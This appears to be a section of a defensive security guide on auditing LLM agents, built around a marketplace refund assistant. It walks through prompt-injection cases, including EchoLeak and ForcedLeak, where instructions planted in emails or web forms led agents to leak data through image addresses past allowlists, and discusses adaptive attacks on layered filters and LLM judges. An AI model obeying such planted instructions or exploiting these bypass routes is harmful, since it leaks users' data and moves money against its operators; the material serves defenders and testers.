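Some newer designs also check where a request came from. *AgentCap* (2026) can permit a payment the user requested while rejecting a recipient taken from a document. *ToolFence* (2026) plans the calls a task needs before the agent reads any untrusted text, and sends any other calls to a separate review. If the accomplice asked only for the parcel's arrival date, the plan should contain no refund. If the accomplice requested a refund, the plan could include one, and the marketplace would still have to find out whether the goods were damaged.

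The source code shows how these versions of the toolkits work by default, not how companies have configured them. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, similarly found that three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, did not by default confine an agent that an attacker had taken over. They ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent, and inspected the code of the other two. They work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents, so they have a commercial interest in the finding.

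### Who should supply the check

The oversight may be in the application rather than the framework. LangChain cannot determine who owns an order or how large a refund the marketplace allows. LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to keep permissions narrow and to assume that a model may use its credentials in any way those permissions allow. Mellafe Zuvic accepts that the documented designs leave the check to the developer and presents the findings as suggestions for stronger defaults, not as software vulnerabilities.

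The toolkits also let developers add a check. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes an optional component that can hold a tool call for human approval if the call's values meet a condition, such as a refund above €100. LangChain evaluates the condition again after the reviewer answers, and if it no longer holds, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, a condition like "today's refunds exceed €1,000" could become false at midnight and let through a refund that the reviewer had rejected. The example in LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop* puts the confirmation in the tool's own code, so developers have to write it into every tool that needs it.

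Stripe also runs a hosted service for agents, which Mellafe Zuvic's audit did not cover. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* marks refunds and money transfers as actions that can require a person's approval. The requirement depends on the action as well as the tool, because one tool handles refunds and many other changes. The documentation describes approval for agents that use a person's login. If the marketplace's assistant has a separate key, the assessor should test whether Stripe still requires approval.

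Better defaults would still help, because developers often leave out protections they have to add themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 internet servers that offer tools to agents, in which more than 40% exposed tools without requiring callers to identify themselves. A framework could block any tool that moves money until the developer supplied a policy, even if the framework's designers didn't know what that policy should contain.

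This oversight may look like a real control in the control record. A developer might state that "the assistant has restricted access to refunds" and name the framework as the enforcing component. Analysts who think the restriction covers individual calls will predict that an improper refund fails, but it will succeed in the test. To confirm the cause, the tester sends the permitted tool a forbidden value, such as another customer's order number, and checks the logs and code for any component that compared the value with a rule.

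### What code analysis can find before an attack

A program can find some oversights by scanning the code. In *AGENT AUDIT*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) present a scanner for agents written in Python. It looks for untrusted text that reaches dangerous operations, user text inserted into system prompts, exposed passwords and keys, and configuration files that give tools too much access. They compared it with two general-purpose scanners on 22 samples containing 42 flaws marked by experts.

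| Scanner | Flaws found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| AGENT AUDIT | 40 | 6 |
| Bandit | 11 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 10 | 0 |

AGENT AUDIT's lead came partly from which flaws the benchmark included. Ten were in configuration files for connecting agents to tools, where the other two scanners found nothing. Another 12 were exposed credentials, and Semgrep found only one of them. Zhang, Nian and Zhao built both the scanner and the benchmark, so AGENT AUDIT may do worse on unfamiliar code. The comparison is slightly uneven because Bandit's hits and misses add up to only 37 flaws.

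The scanner follows data only within a single function, so it could miss cases where one function fetches a delivery note and another acts on it. It also does not run prompt injection attacks. Even a more thorough analysis of the application's code could not show which parts of a prompt affect the model's output, because that depends on the model's internal numbers. *Sightline* (2026) explains that an analysis can assume every part matters, but it will then flag a lot of data that did not affect the output.

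A scanner also has trouble detecting that a rule is missing, such as the ownership check that the marketplace's early lookup tool lacked. AGENT AUDIT gives a suspicious operation inside a tool a starting confidence of 0.90. If the code passes the order number to the database separately from the command, which stops an attacker from inserting commands, the scanner multiplies this by 0.20. The result is 0.18, and the scanner suppresses findings below 0.30 as likely false positives. Nobody could insert a command, but the tool would still return other customers' orders.

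The assessor therefore has to look for missing rules by hand. For each value in a sensitive tool request, they ask what the value may be and which component checks it. The marketplace's refund tool might need these checks:

| Value in the request | What it may be | Where the check belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | An order that belongs to the logged-in customer | Order service |
| Amount | At most the price paid, minus earlier refunds | Payment service |
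| Destination | The card that paid for the order | Payment service |
| Reason | Damaged goods | Warehouse record or an employee's decision |

If the assessor cannot find the code for one of these checks, they add a prediction that a request with an unacceptable value will succeed.

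## Wrong assumptions about the model provider

The marketplace can read and change the code behind its refund tool, but the model runs on another company's computers. The marketplace's engineers may believe that the provider filters delivery notes, deletes customers' messages, or keeps the model the same from month to month. If any of these beliefs is wrong, the assistant has a security gap that nobody will find by reading the marketplace's code.

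### Who is responsible for what

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* divides responsibility according to how an organisation gets its model:

| Arrangement | What the builder of the application has to secure |
|---|---|
| Rents a model that the supplier runs | The application, prompts, retrieved data, identities, tool permissions, handling of output, and monitoring |
| Runs a model that somebody else trained | All of the above, plus the choice of model, the integrity of its files, and the servers |
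| Trains or adapts a model | All of the above, plus the training data, the evaluation and the decision to release |

If a builder adapts a model that the supplier still runs, the two share these duties.

One product can combine all three arrangements. The marketplace rents its main model, but it might also run its own input filter and adapt an embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers so that software can find similar passages. OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends recording responsibility for each component rather than for the whole product.

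A third company, the cloud host, is often involved. Businesses can use Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or directly from Anthropic. The host may control the logs, storage and login system, and a protection that Anthropic describes for its own service may work differently there. Before reading any documentation, the assessor should find out which company's service receives the assistant's requests.

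A builder who rents a model is still responsible for the result. If the marketplace can't build a control itself, OWASP AI Exchange advises requiring it from the supplier and checking the supplier's evidence.

### Six assumptions and the evidence for each

| Assumption | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| A filter checks delivery notes and is on | Current documentation for the service in use, the account's configuration, and a filter log for a test note |
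| The provider deletes messages on time | The contract and the account's retention setting; only the provider can confirm the deletion |
| Other customers can learn nothing about the assistant's prompts | Documentation on what customers share, and a test with two separate accounts |
| A key opens only the intended service | The key's restrictions, and a harmless request to the other services |
| The named model answers every request | The model name in each response, the documentation on substitutes, and the provider's answer to a direct question |
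| The provider announces changes | The contract's terms on notice, and an unchanged set of attacks that the marketplace repeats |

A contract is usually better evidence of a promise than a web page, because the provider can edit the page at any time. But a contract does not show how the system behaves. A direct test shows this only for the day of the test and the account used.

An assessor cannot answer some questions about the provider by testing from outside. For example, the marketplace can see that an old conversation has disappeared from its account, but not whether a copy remains in a backup. In these cases, the assessor should record the provider's answer as a stated control, with the date and the name of the person who gave it.

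### What a filter covers

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes probes that look for injected instructions by "inspecting tool results before the model acts on them". Those tool results would include delivery notes, since the order-lookup tool returns them. But Anthropic says it runs the probes "across many of our products", and the marketplace's assistant is not an Anthropic product, so the probes may not cover it.

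The default also depends on the product. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can use a browser, always runs the probes. Claude Code's default mode combines them with a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. These defaults don't establish that the probes check requests from the marketplace's software. The engineers need documentation for the service they use, or an answer from Anthropic. A failed attack would not prove that the probes were running, since the model might have ignored the instruction.

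A filter's name may also suggest the wrong purpose. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. A request to refund an intact vase falls into neither category, but an engineer who learns that "safety classifiers are on by default" could easily mark prompt injection as covered.

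### How long the provider keeps data

A provider's data retention rules can change when a customer switches models. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customers' data for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, although paying users of its earlier models could opt out. Anthropic said it would use the data to detect new kinds of attack, not to train models. A marketplace that had opted out under an older model would have lost that protection by moving to Fable 5.

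In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) promised that "eligible customers will receive ZDR" (zero data retention) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system was ready. The promise covers only those two models, and the marketplace would need written confirmation of its eligibility before relying on it.

Anthropic began releasing an early version of the system in November. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, explains that customers still have to keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage. The customer holds the encryption keys, the cloud host runs Anthropic's scanning software on the stored data, and Anthropic receives an alert about a suspected attack but has no access to the related data.

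The marketplace would itself keep its customers' messages, and would have to protect them and delete them on time. An engineer who read only the headline might wrongly tell customers that nobody keeps their messages.

OpenAI also offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models, according to Metz. It is testing a way to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its computers process them. Data retention at both companies depends on the customer, so the assessor should check the marketplace's own contract and settings for each model it uses.

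### Whether customers are isolated

Providers use prompt caching to save computing power and start replies sooner. They store the work a model has done on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text. If all customers share one cache, a stranger can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text, and learn from a fast reply that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

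Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. They used one account as the victim and another as the attacker:

1. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times.
2. The attacker sent a prompt that matched the first 95% of it, and the researchers measured how long the first token of the reply took.
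3. They also timed new random prompts, which could not be in the cache.
4. After 250 timings of each kind, they tested whether the matching prompts were faster. They set the threshold so that chance alone would produce a positive result less than once in 100 million tests.

An audit found caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, customers in different organisations shared a cache. With 25 victim requests per timing, a test used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models audited.

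OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as the company's documentation stated, but its embedding model text-embedding-3-small shared a cache across all customers. If the marketplace used both, testing only the chat model would not have revealed that the embedding model's cache was shared between customers.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days to respond. At least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out. The results are two years old, so they are a reason to repeat the test but don't show how any provider's service behaves today.

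The leak was also limited. The researchers could not read other customers' prompts, because they could not reliably detect a single extra matching token. Repeating a guess did not help much, since the first attempt put the guess itself in the cache. To learn anything about a ticket, an attacker would need the assistant's system prompt word for word, because a match has to start at the beginning. Gu and colleagues think a known template with a gap for personal details might be easier to attack.

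A provider may use a cache even when a test finds no difference in timing. DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens read from its cache, yet the researchers found no significant difference in its response times. They instead used the token counts to confirm that DeepSeek kept its users' caches separate.

Another company between the marketplace and the provider could undo this separation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers. If a gateway uses one account for all its customers, a provider that separates organisations might treat them all as one organisation. The assessor should therefore ask whose account the provider sees, and run the two-account test through the gateway.

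### What a key permits

An API key is a code that a program sends with its requests to an online service. For years Google told developers that the keys for services such as Google Maps were not secrets. Developers followed Google's instructions and pasted the keys into public web pages, and Google used them to identify which project to bill.

*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon) describes how Google API keys on public web pages became dangerous. If anyone on a team turned on Google's Gemini model in a cloud project, the project's existing unrestricted keys also gained access to Gemini, and Google sent no warning. A stranger who copied a key from a web page could then read files the project had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges on its account.

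Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched a public archive of about 700 tebibytes of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. The researchers successfully used it to request a list of models from Gemini.

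Google's position changed over the following months:

| Date | What Google did |
|---|---|
| November 25, 2025 | Replied, four days after the report, that the behaviour was intended |
| December 2, 2025 | Reclassified it as a bug, after seeing examples from its own websites |
| December 12, 2025 | Shared a repair plan and began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini |
| January 13, 2026 | Classified the flaw as a privilege escalation, meaning that it gave somebody more access than they should have |
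| June 19, 2026 | Stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini |

Google said it made the June change because of "unauthorized usage and billing risks". It planned to stop accepting the old type of key for Gemini entirely by September, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). The new type of key is tied to a specific program's identity and works only with Gemini by default (copy of Google's documentation at Tech Dev Notes, 2026).

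Between the disclosure and the repair, developers reported large bills. Truffle Security cites a Reddit post in which one developer reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of the theft of a Gemini key. These are the developers' own accounts, and nobody has counted how many of the 2,863 keys attackers used.

Suppose the marketplace shows parcels on a Google map. A 2023 entry in its control record might read "the map key is safe to publish", with Google's documentation as the source. The entry was correct until a colleague turned on Gemini in the same project for an experiment. The assessor can check the key's restrictions and then use the key to request Gemini's list of models. Google should refuse the request. The marketplace should repeat this check whenever somebody turns on another service in the project.

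### Which model answers

A provider could save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways to hide this. The provider could use a compressed version of the advertised model, substitute another model for a random share of requests, or recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model. The customer sees only text, so they can tell little from a single answer about which model produced it.

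Honest providers run the same model with different settings and software, which makes substitutes harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual responses that the advertised model would be unlikely to generate at any temperature. It uses 143,955 responses collected through OpenRouter from 26 honest services running one of two openly available models and from seven services running substitutes. The test wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute generated 10% of the responses, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested.

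An alarm from such a test is a reason to question the provider, but it doesn't prove cheating. If one service in 20 used substitutes, and the test had exactly these two rates, only about a third of its alarms would be correct. The method also works best for open models, because an auditor can run a trusted copy to judge which answers are unlikely, while the marketplace has no such copy of a closed model.

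Some model substitution is public knowledge. According to Help Net Security, when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers if the request concerned cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers if it concerned biology. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers of the original Fable 5 could not easily tell which model they were getting. The fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%. An assessor who tests the assistant should log which model answered each attack, because a ticket that looks like hacking may go to a different model than an ordinary ticket would.

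Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that worked without notifying the user. According to iTnews, it made the model less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing advanced AI. Two days after the system card's date, Anthropic added a note that an earlier version of the card had described the "initial version" of these safeguards. The marketplace's tickets would be very unlikely to trigger the safeguard, but it shows that the model name in a response does not fully describe how the provider handled the request.

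The marketplace can also miss a change that the provider does not hide. Gray Swan, which tests Anthropic's models from outside, had labelled some earlier runs "without thinking", meaning without extended reasoning before the answer. The newer models had been reasoning in those runs because Anthropic had changed the default for requests that left the setting blank. Anthropic corrected the results in September. It is safer to set every option explicitly and to keep repeating a fixed set of attacks, since results can also change between test dates for no visible reason.

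### False claims and misread claims

When a belief about the provider turns out to be wrong, the assessor has to find out whether the provider's claim was false or the builder misread it. The assessor starts with the provider's exact words, their date, and the product and conditions they cover. A test has to stay within those limits to refute the provider's claim, because a test outside them can refute only what the builder assumed.

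In the worked example with the provider's filter, the documentation accurately stated that the filter covered only user messages, but the engineers misread it. The caching audit confirmed that OpenAI's claim about its chat model was also accurate. The claim would have been false if the audit had found two organisations sharing that model's cache. The embedding model's shared cache contradicted OpenAI's documentation only if the documentation covered that model too.

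Google's advice about keys belongs in neither group. The developers understood it correctly, and it was reasonable when Google gave it, but it became wrong when Google let the same keys give access to a new service. Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, which shows that a provider may not accept that there is a problem until someone produces an example it recognises.

If the provider's claim is false, the provider can make the lasting repair, and the marketplace should report the gap because other customers probably have it too. If the engineers misread the claim, a report will achieve nothing and they have to add the missing control themselves. In either case, the engineers may need a temporary control. For example, Google took almost seven months after the report to stop accepting unrestricted keys, but a developer could replace an exposed key the same day.

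### How to read a published attack rate

Providers' figures on prompt injection are easy to misread even when they are accurate. An engineer might see that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time and record that the model stops 99.9% of injections. That figure comes from Gray Swan's benchmark and describes a single attempt with one of a fixed set of attacks. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 1.0%. The same system card from Anthropic contains these results for the same model:

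| Task | Attempts per scenario | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first automated attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

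In the browser row, the last column also includes the filter on dangerous tool calls. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so these figures are for the previous version.

Both coding attackers faced the same 40 scenarios with the same number of attempts, but the second had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Claude Opus 5 with thinking on, the first attacker had a success rate of 2.68% and the second 90.93%. Opus 5 also looked more resistant than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but less resistant against the second.

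Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attackers had practised on the same scenarios they were scored on. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target system this well, and making many attempts increases the chance of detection. However, a seller with an accomplice can practise on the marketplace's live assistant as long as nobody notices.

The probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38. The success rate matters more if the marketplace blocks an account after one suspicious ticket, while the number of scenarios with at least one success matters more if an attacker can keep trying.

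The figures without probes are probably the better starting point for the marketplace until it has established that the probes check its requests. Comparisons between companies need the same care. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Anthropic's models ran without their special protection against injection, while the others ran on their public services, which may have included such protection.

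In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response, so the 9.26% figure almost entirely measures the older model. In the second test, attacks succeeded only on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The cybersecurity classifier had already diverted the other requests, so those 2,826 are not a fair sample of attacks. The marketplace's tickets are about parcels and refunds, so the classifier would probably divert few of them. The marketplace's assistant might do much better than 56.87%, but nobody has shown this for attacks designed to obtain refunds.

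On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate at which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts varied by task: 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used other tools. The marketplace's assistant is closest to the last group, and the benchmark counts unintended payments as a harmful effect. But the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic warns that such sets can give a false sense of security.

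The marketplace can use such figures to choose which models to try first. For the control record, it needs a rate measured on its own assistant, with its own system prompt, refund tool and delivery notes. It also needs a log of which model and filters handled each attempt.

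## Controls that another part of the system cancels

The marketplace can build, turn on and test a control and still have a gap, because another component may cancel its effect. In the worked example, the email program did this by turning web addresses back into links.

An assessor can call a control nullified only if it stops an attack when tested alone and the same attack succeeds in the assembled system while the control is on.

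| Control | Tested alone | In the assembled system |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | There is nothing to test | The attack succeeds |
| Disabled | Stops the attack once somebody turns it on | The attack succeeds, and the configuration shows that the control is off |
| Weak | Misses the attack | The attack succeeds although the control examined it |
| Nullified | Stops the attack | The attack succeeds although the control is on |

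Few controls that interpret language stop every attack, so the assessor often has to compare success rates. Suppose a filter stops 190 of 200 attacks when tested alone. In the assembled system, 60 of the same 200 attacks succeed with the filter on and 62 succeed with it off. Other components have cancelled nearly all of the filter's effect. If no attacks had succeeded with the filter on or off, the filter could still be a useful backup.

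### Four mechanisms and where they appear in the log

When a later component undoes what a control did, the control's own log shows no fault, so the evidence appears at the last of the four logged stages, where the effect occurs. The assessor should save both the control's output and what finally reached the customer, and compare them.

**The data takes another path.** Suppose every customer message passes through the marketplace's input filter. An engineer then adds a program that transcribes the writing in customers' photographs and puts it into the prompt after the filter has run. The filter still stops the same words if a customer types them. The gap is visible at the first stage because the text sent to the model contains a passage for which the filter has no entry. This is a nullified control because the filter covered everything customers could send until the new program opened a way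 around it. If the filter had never had that coverage, the gap would be a design oversight.

**A trusted exception is too broad.** Many controls block everything except the items on an approved list. An attacker who can act through an approved item gets past the control without breaking it. The third stage, where the system allows or blocks the action, shows that the control ran and allowed it. The log should also name the exception that matched, because otherwise the entry looks like any other permitted request.

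**Two safeguards share a weakness.** The log contains a verdict from each safeguard, and both let the attack through. These verdicts belong to the first stage for filters on the model's input, and to the third for checks on tool requests. This mechanism stretches the definition a little, since neither safeguard undoes the other's work, but the marketplace does not get the extra protection it expected from having two.

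### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, instructions planted in it could make Copilot put private data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then request the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker.

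*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) lists four protections that the attack got past. The last column of the table uses the definitions above.

| Stated control | What got past it | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for planted instructions | An email worded as a request to its human reader | Weak |
| Removal of outside links from answers | A less common notation for links | Weak, or nullified by the chat page |
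| Browser policy that loads images only from approved domains | An approved Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses | Nullified |
| Citation of the sources behind an answer | A request in the email to leave the citation out | Weak, because it depended on the model |

The browser policy is the clearest case because Ravia reports both a blocked request and a successful bypass. The browser refused to load an image directly from an outside server. It did load one through the Teams service, which was on the approved list. The policy worked as Microsoft had configured it, but the Teams service made the request to the outside server that the policy was meant to prevent.

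The link remover is harder to classify. A tester could have exposed the flaw by running the remover on its own with a link in the less common notation. But the tester would have needed to know which notations the chat page turns into links, and that depends on a different component.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches each step of the attack to controls in NIST's catalogue. "Boundary protection" appears beside both the image and the Teams service. An assessor working from the catalogue could mark that control as present because of the browser policy and never examine the Teams service.

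Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft made the first repairs in April 2025 and the full fix, on its own servers, in May. Microsoft published its advisory on June 11. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, gives Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and includes an entry from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none".

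Ravia says Aim Labs knows of no setting that a customer's administrator could have used to prevent the attack. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making existing controls look inadequate. However, Microsoft accepted the report and fixed the flaw.

### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce Agentforce is a platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. On July 28, 2025, Noma Security reported a flaw in it called ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker submitted instructions through a public web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent followed those instructions and put data from customer records into the address of an image.

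Salesforce had a browser policy that blocked images from domains it had not approved. One of the approved domains had expired, and anyone could buy it for about $5. Willison writes that researchers registered it and showed customer data arriving in their server's logs.

The browser policy's exception for an approved domain became dangerous when the domain's registration lapsed but its trusted status remained, as Noma points out in a passage quoted by Salesforce Ben. An attacker could then cancel the control without changing Salesforce's software. A log of the policy's decisions would have shown only a permitted request to an approved domain, so somebody would have had to check who owned the domain to notice the problem.

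Salesforce took back the domain and released patches that stop agents from sending output to addresses that are not on a trusted list. It said that the services underlying Agentforce would enforce the list. Both parts of the repair were needed, because a check against a list that still contained the expired domain would have permitted the same image.

The Hacker News reports Noma's demonstration but no attack by anyone else. It recommends that customers search their existing enquiries for unusual instructions.

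That August, Salesforce also made agents ask for confirmation before actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, according to its *Security Advisories*. This reduces the damage that planted instructions can do, but it would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the browser loads an image without the agent taking any of those actions.

### What a second safeguard adds

Companies often respond to an imperfect filter by adding another, a strategy called defence in depth. If two filters each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks and their failures are independent, the second misses 10 of the 100 that got past the first, so 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, all 100, or 10%, get past both.

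Most pairs probably lie somewhere between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that examine the same input. If they miss shares p and q of attacks, the share that both miss is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures have correlation ρ, the share of attacks that both miss is 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the 1% rate for independent filters.

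*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for safeguards that check an agent's proposed actions before they run. The test set contained 1,119 actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One safeguard was a program that used 174 rules to match patterns in an action's text, and the others were LLM judges. The table shows how often two of the safeguard pairs missed a dangerous action.

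| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule program and Claude Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The Haiku judge missed 59 dangerous actions, and the Opus judge also missed 29 (49%) of them. The rule program missed only 7 (12%) of the 59 actions that the Opus judge missed, which is close to its usual miss rate.

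Yang expresses the result as a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g.

P is the share of attacks that every safeguard misses, and g is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. Two independent safeguards would score 2. The two Claude judges scored 1.32 together, and the rule program paired with the Opus judge scored 2.06. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. A DeepSeek judge scored between 1.31 and 1.43 when Yang paired it with each of the other four judges.

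Adding an independent safeguard is useful only if it also catches attacks. The rule program missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions involving cloud services, databases and similar systems, which the standard rules did not target. Adding rules for cloud services reduced its miss rate on the full set from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise an improvement that gives no added protection to a customer who already has those judges.

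Yang also found that how uncertain verdicts were counted could change the conclusions. A judge could answer "review", which passes the case to a person. The OpenAI judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if "review" counted as stopping the action, and 9.8% if it did not. The marketplace should use the higher figure unless somebody examines those cases before the action runs.

The study does not establish that rules and judges fail independently. Yang detected no correlation between their failures in the main test set, but had too little data to rule one out. The failures did overlap on another team's collection of risky code. Neither test included an attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

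### Attacking the assembled layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers. They protected Vicuna-7B, a small, older model, with seven safeguards and tried to make it answer 100 harmful requests. One safeguard, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, let through only 3% of attacks, so they also tested the other six without it.

When those six controls were attacked separately, 47% of attempts got past all six. When the six were combined in one system, 57% of attempts succeeded. The strongest control let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points, rather than the 17 expected from the separate tests.

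Part of this discrepancy comes from chance in the separate tests, not from interactions between safeguards. Two of the safeguards blocked almost none of the attacks, so combining them should have changed very little. Yet the attack success rate predicted from the separate tests was 65% for this pair, while the actual rate was 72%, close to the 74% for the unprotected model. If an attack fails by chance in one safeguard's test, the prediction counts it as blocked by the pair, although the same attack might work on the next try.

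The strongest safeguard was also less dependable than the 3% figure suggests. A different kind of attack, in which a model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded against it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. These rates come from an old model, so they are weak evidence about current products. However, the separate tests also underestimated attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat, predicting that 1.3% would beat the six layers when 6.3% did.

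Neither study could show why safeguards fail together. They might share a flaw, or some attacks might be hard for any safeguard to detect. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that differences in attack difficulty explain 71% of the association between failures on Vicuna but only 34% on Llama 2. Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty is measured. Whichever explanation is right, adding a second LLM that reads the same text may not solve the problem. An enforced control, such as the payment service's €500 limit, is a better addition to a filter.

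### Testing controls together

Ordinary logs usually cannot show how much two filters overlap. If the filters run in sequence, the second never receives what the first blocked. On the test copy, the marketplace should send every attack to both filters and record both results.

Suppose the marketplace has one filter for delivery notes and another for refund requests, and each misses 20 of 200 attacks. If their failures were independent, about two attacks would get past both. If 11 get past both, the correlation between their failures is 0.5, and the second filter stops only 9 of the 20 attacks that reach it. The marketplace can compare that benefit with the filter's cost.

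The tester also needs a run with every control off. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a perfect correlation between two safeguards because neither had blocked any of the 800 prompts in that test. Both were passing the model's answers through unchanged, so the correlation was not the evidence of a shared flaw that it appeared to be.

After measuring the overlap, the tester should run an adaptive attack on the whole system, then send it harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests. When each safeguard ran alone, 60 of the requests were refused under at least one of them. The full system refused 83, including 23 that had been answered under each safeguard alone. Two of the safeguards changed how the model generated its answer, so together they could cause refusals that neither caused alone. A marketplace that added up separate test results would underestimate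 how many honest customers it was turning away.

### Moving the check and keeping it current

A check is most reliable in the last component the company controls before the harm occurs, which for a refund is the payment service. A check there covers every path to the harm, and no later component can undo it.

The last component can be hard to identify. In EchoLeak, the Teams service sent the request that carried the data outside, so that service needed its own check on where it could send requests. The browser policy had seemed to be in the right place because the browser loaded the image. If the marketplace allows images from its own domains, the assessor should look for any service on those domains that fetches an address that someone else supplies.

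After a repair, the tester checks the control alone again and reruns the attack on the assembled system. The marketplace should rerun that attack whenever another component on the path changes.

Some changes happen without a software release. A domain can expire, as in ForcedLeak, and a provider can substitute a different model. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of test cases, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. For 36 of those 50, only the model name recorded with each call revealed the switch. The marketplace therefore needs scheduled tests as well as tests before each release. A program can check daily that each approved domain still belongs to the expected owner, and every exception can expire on a set date unless somebody reviews and renews it.
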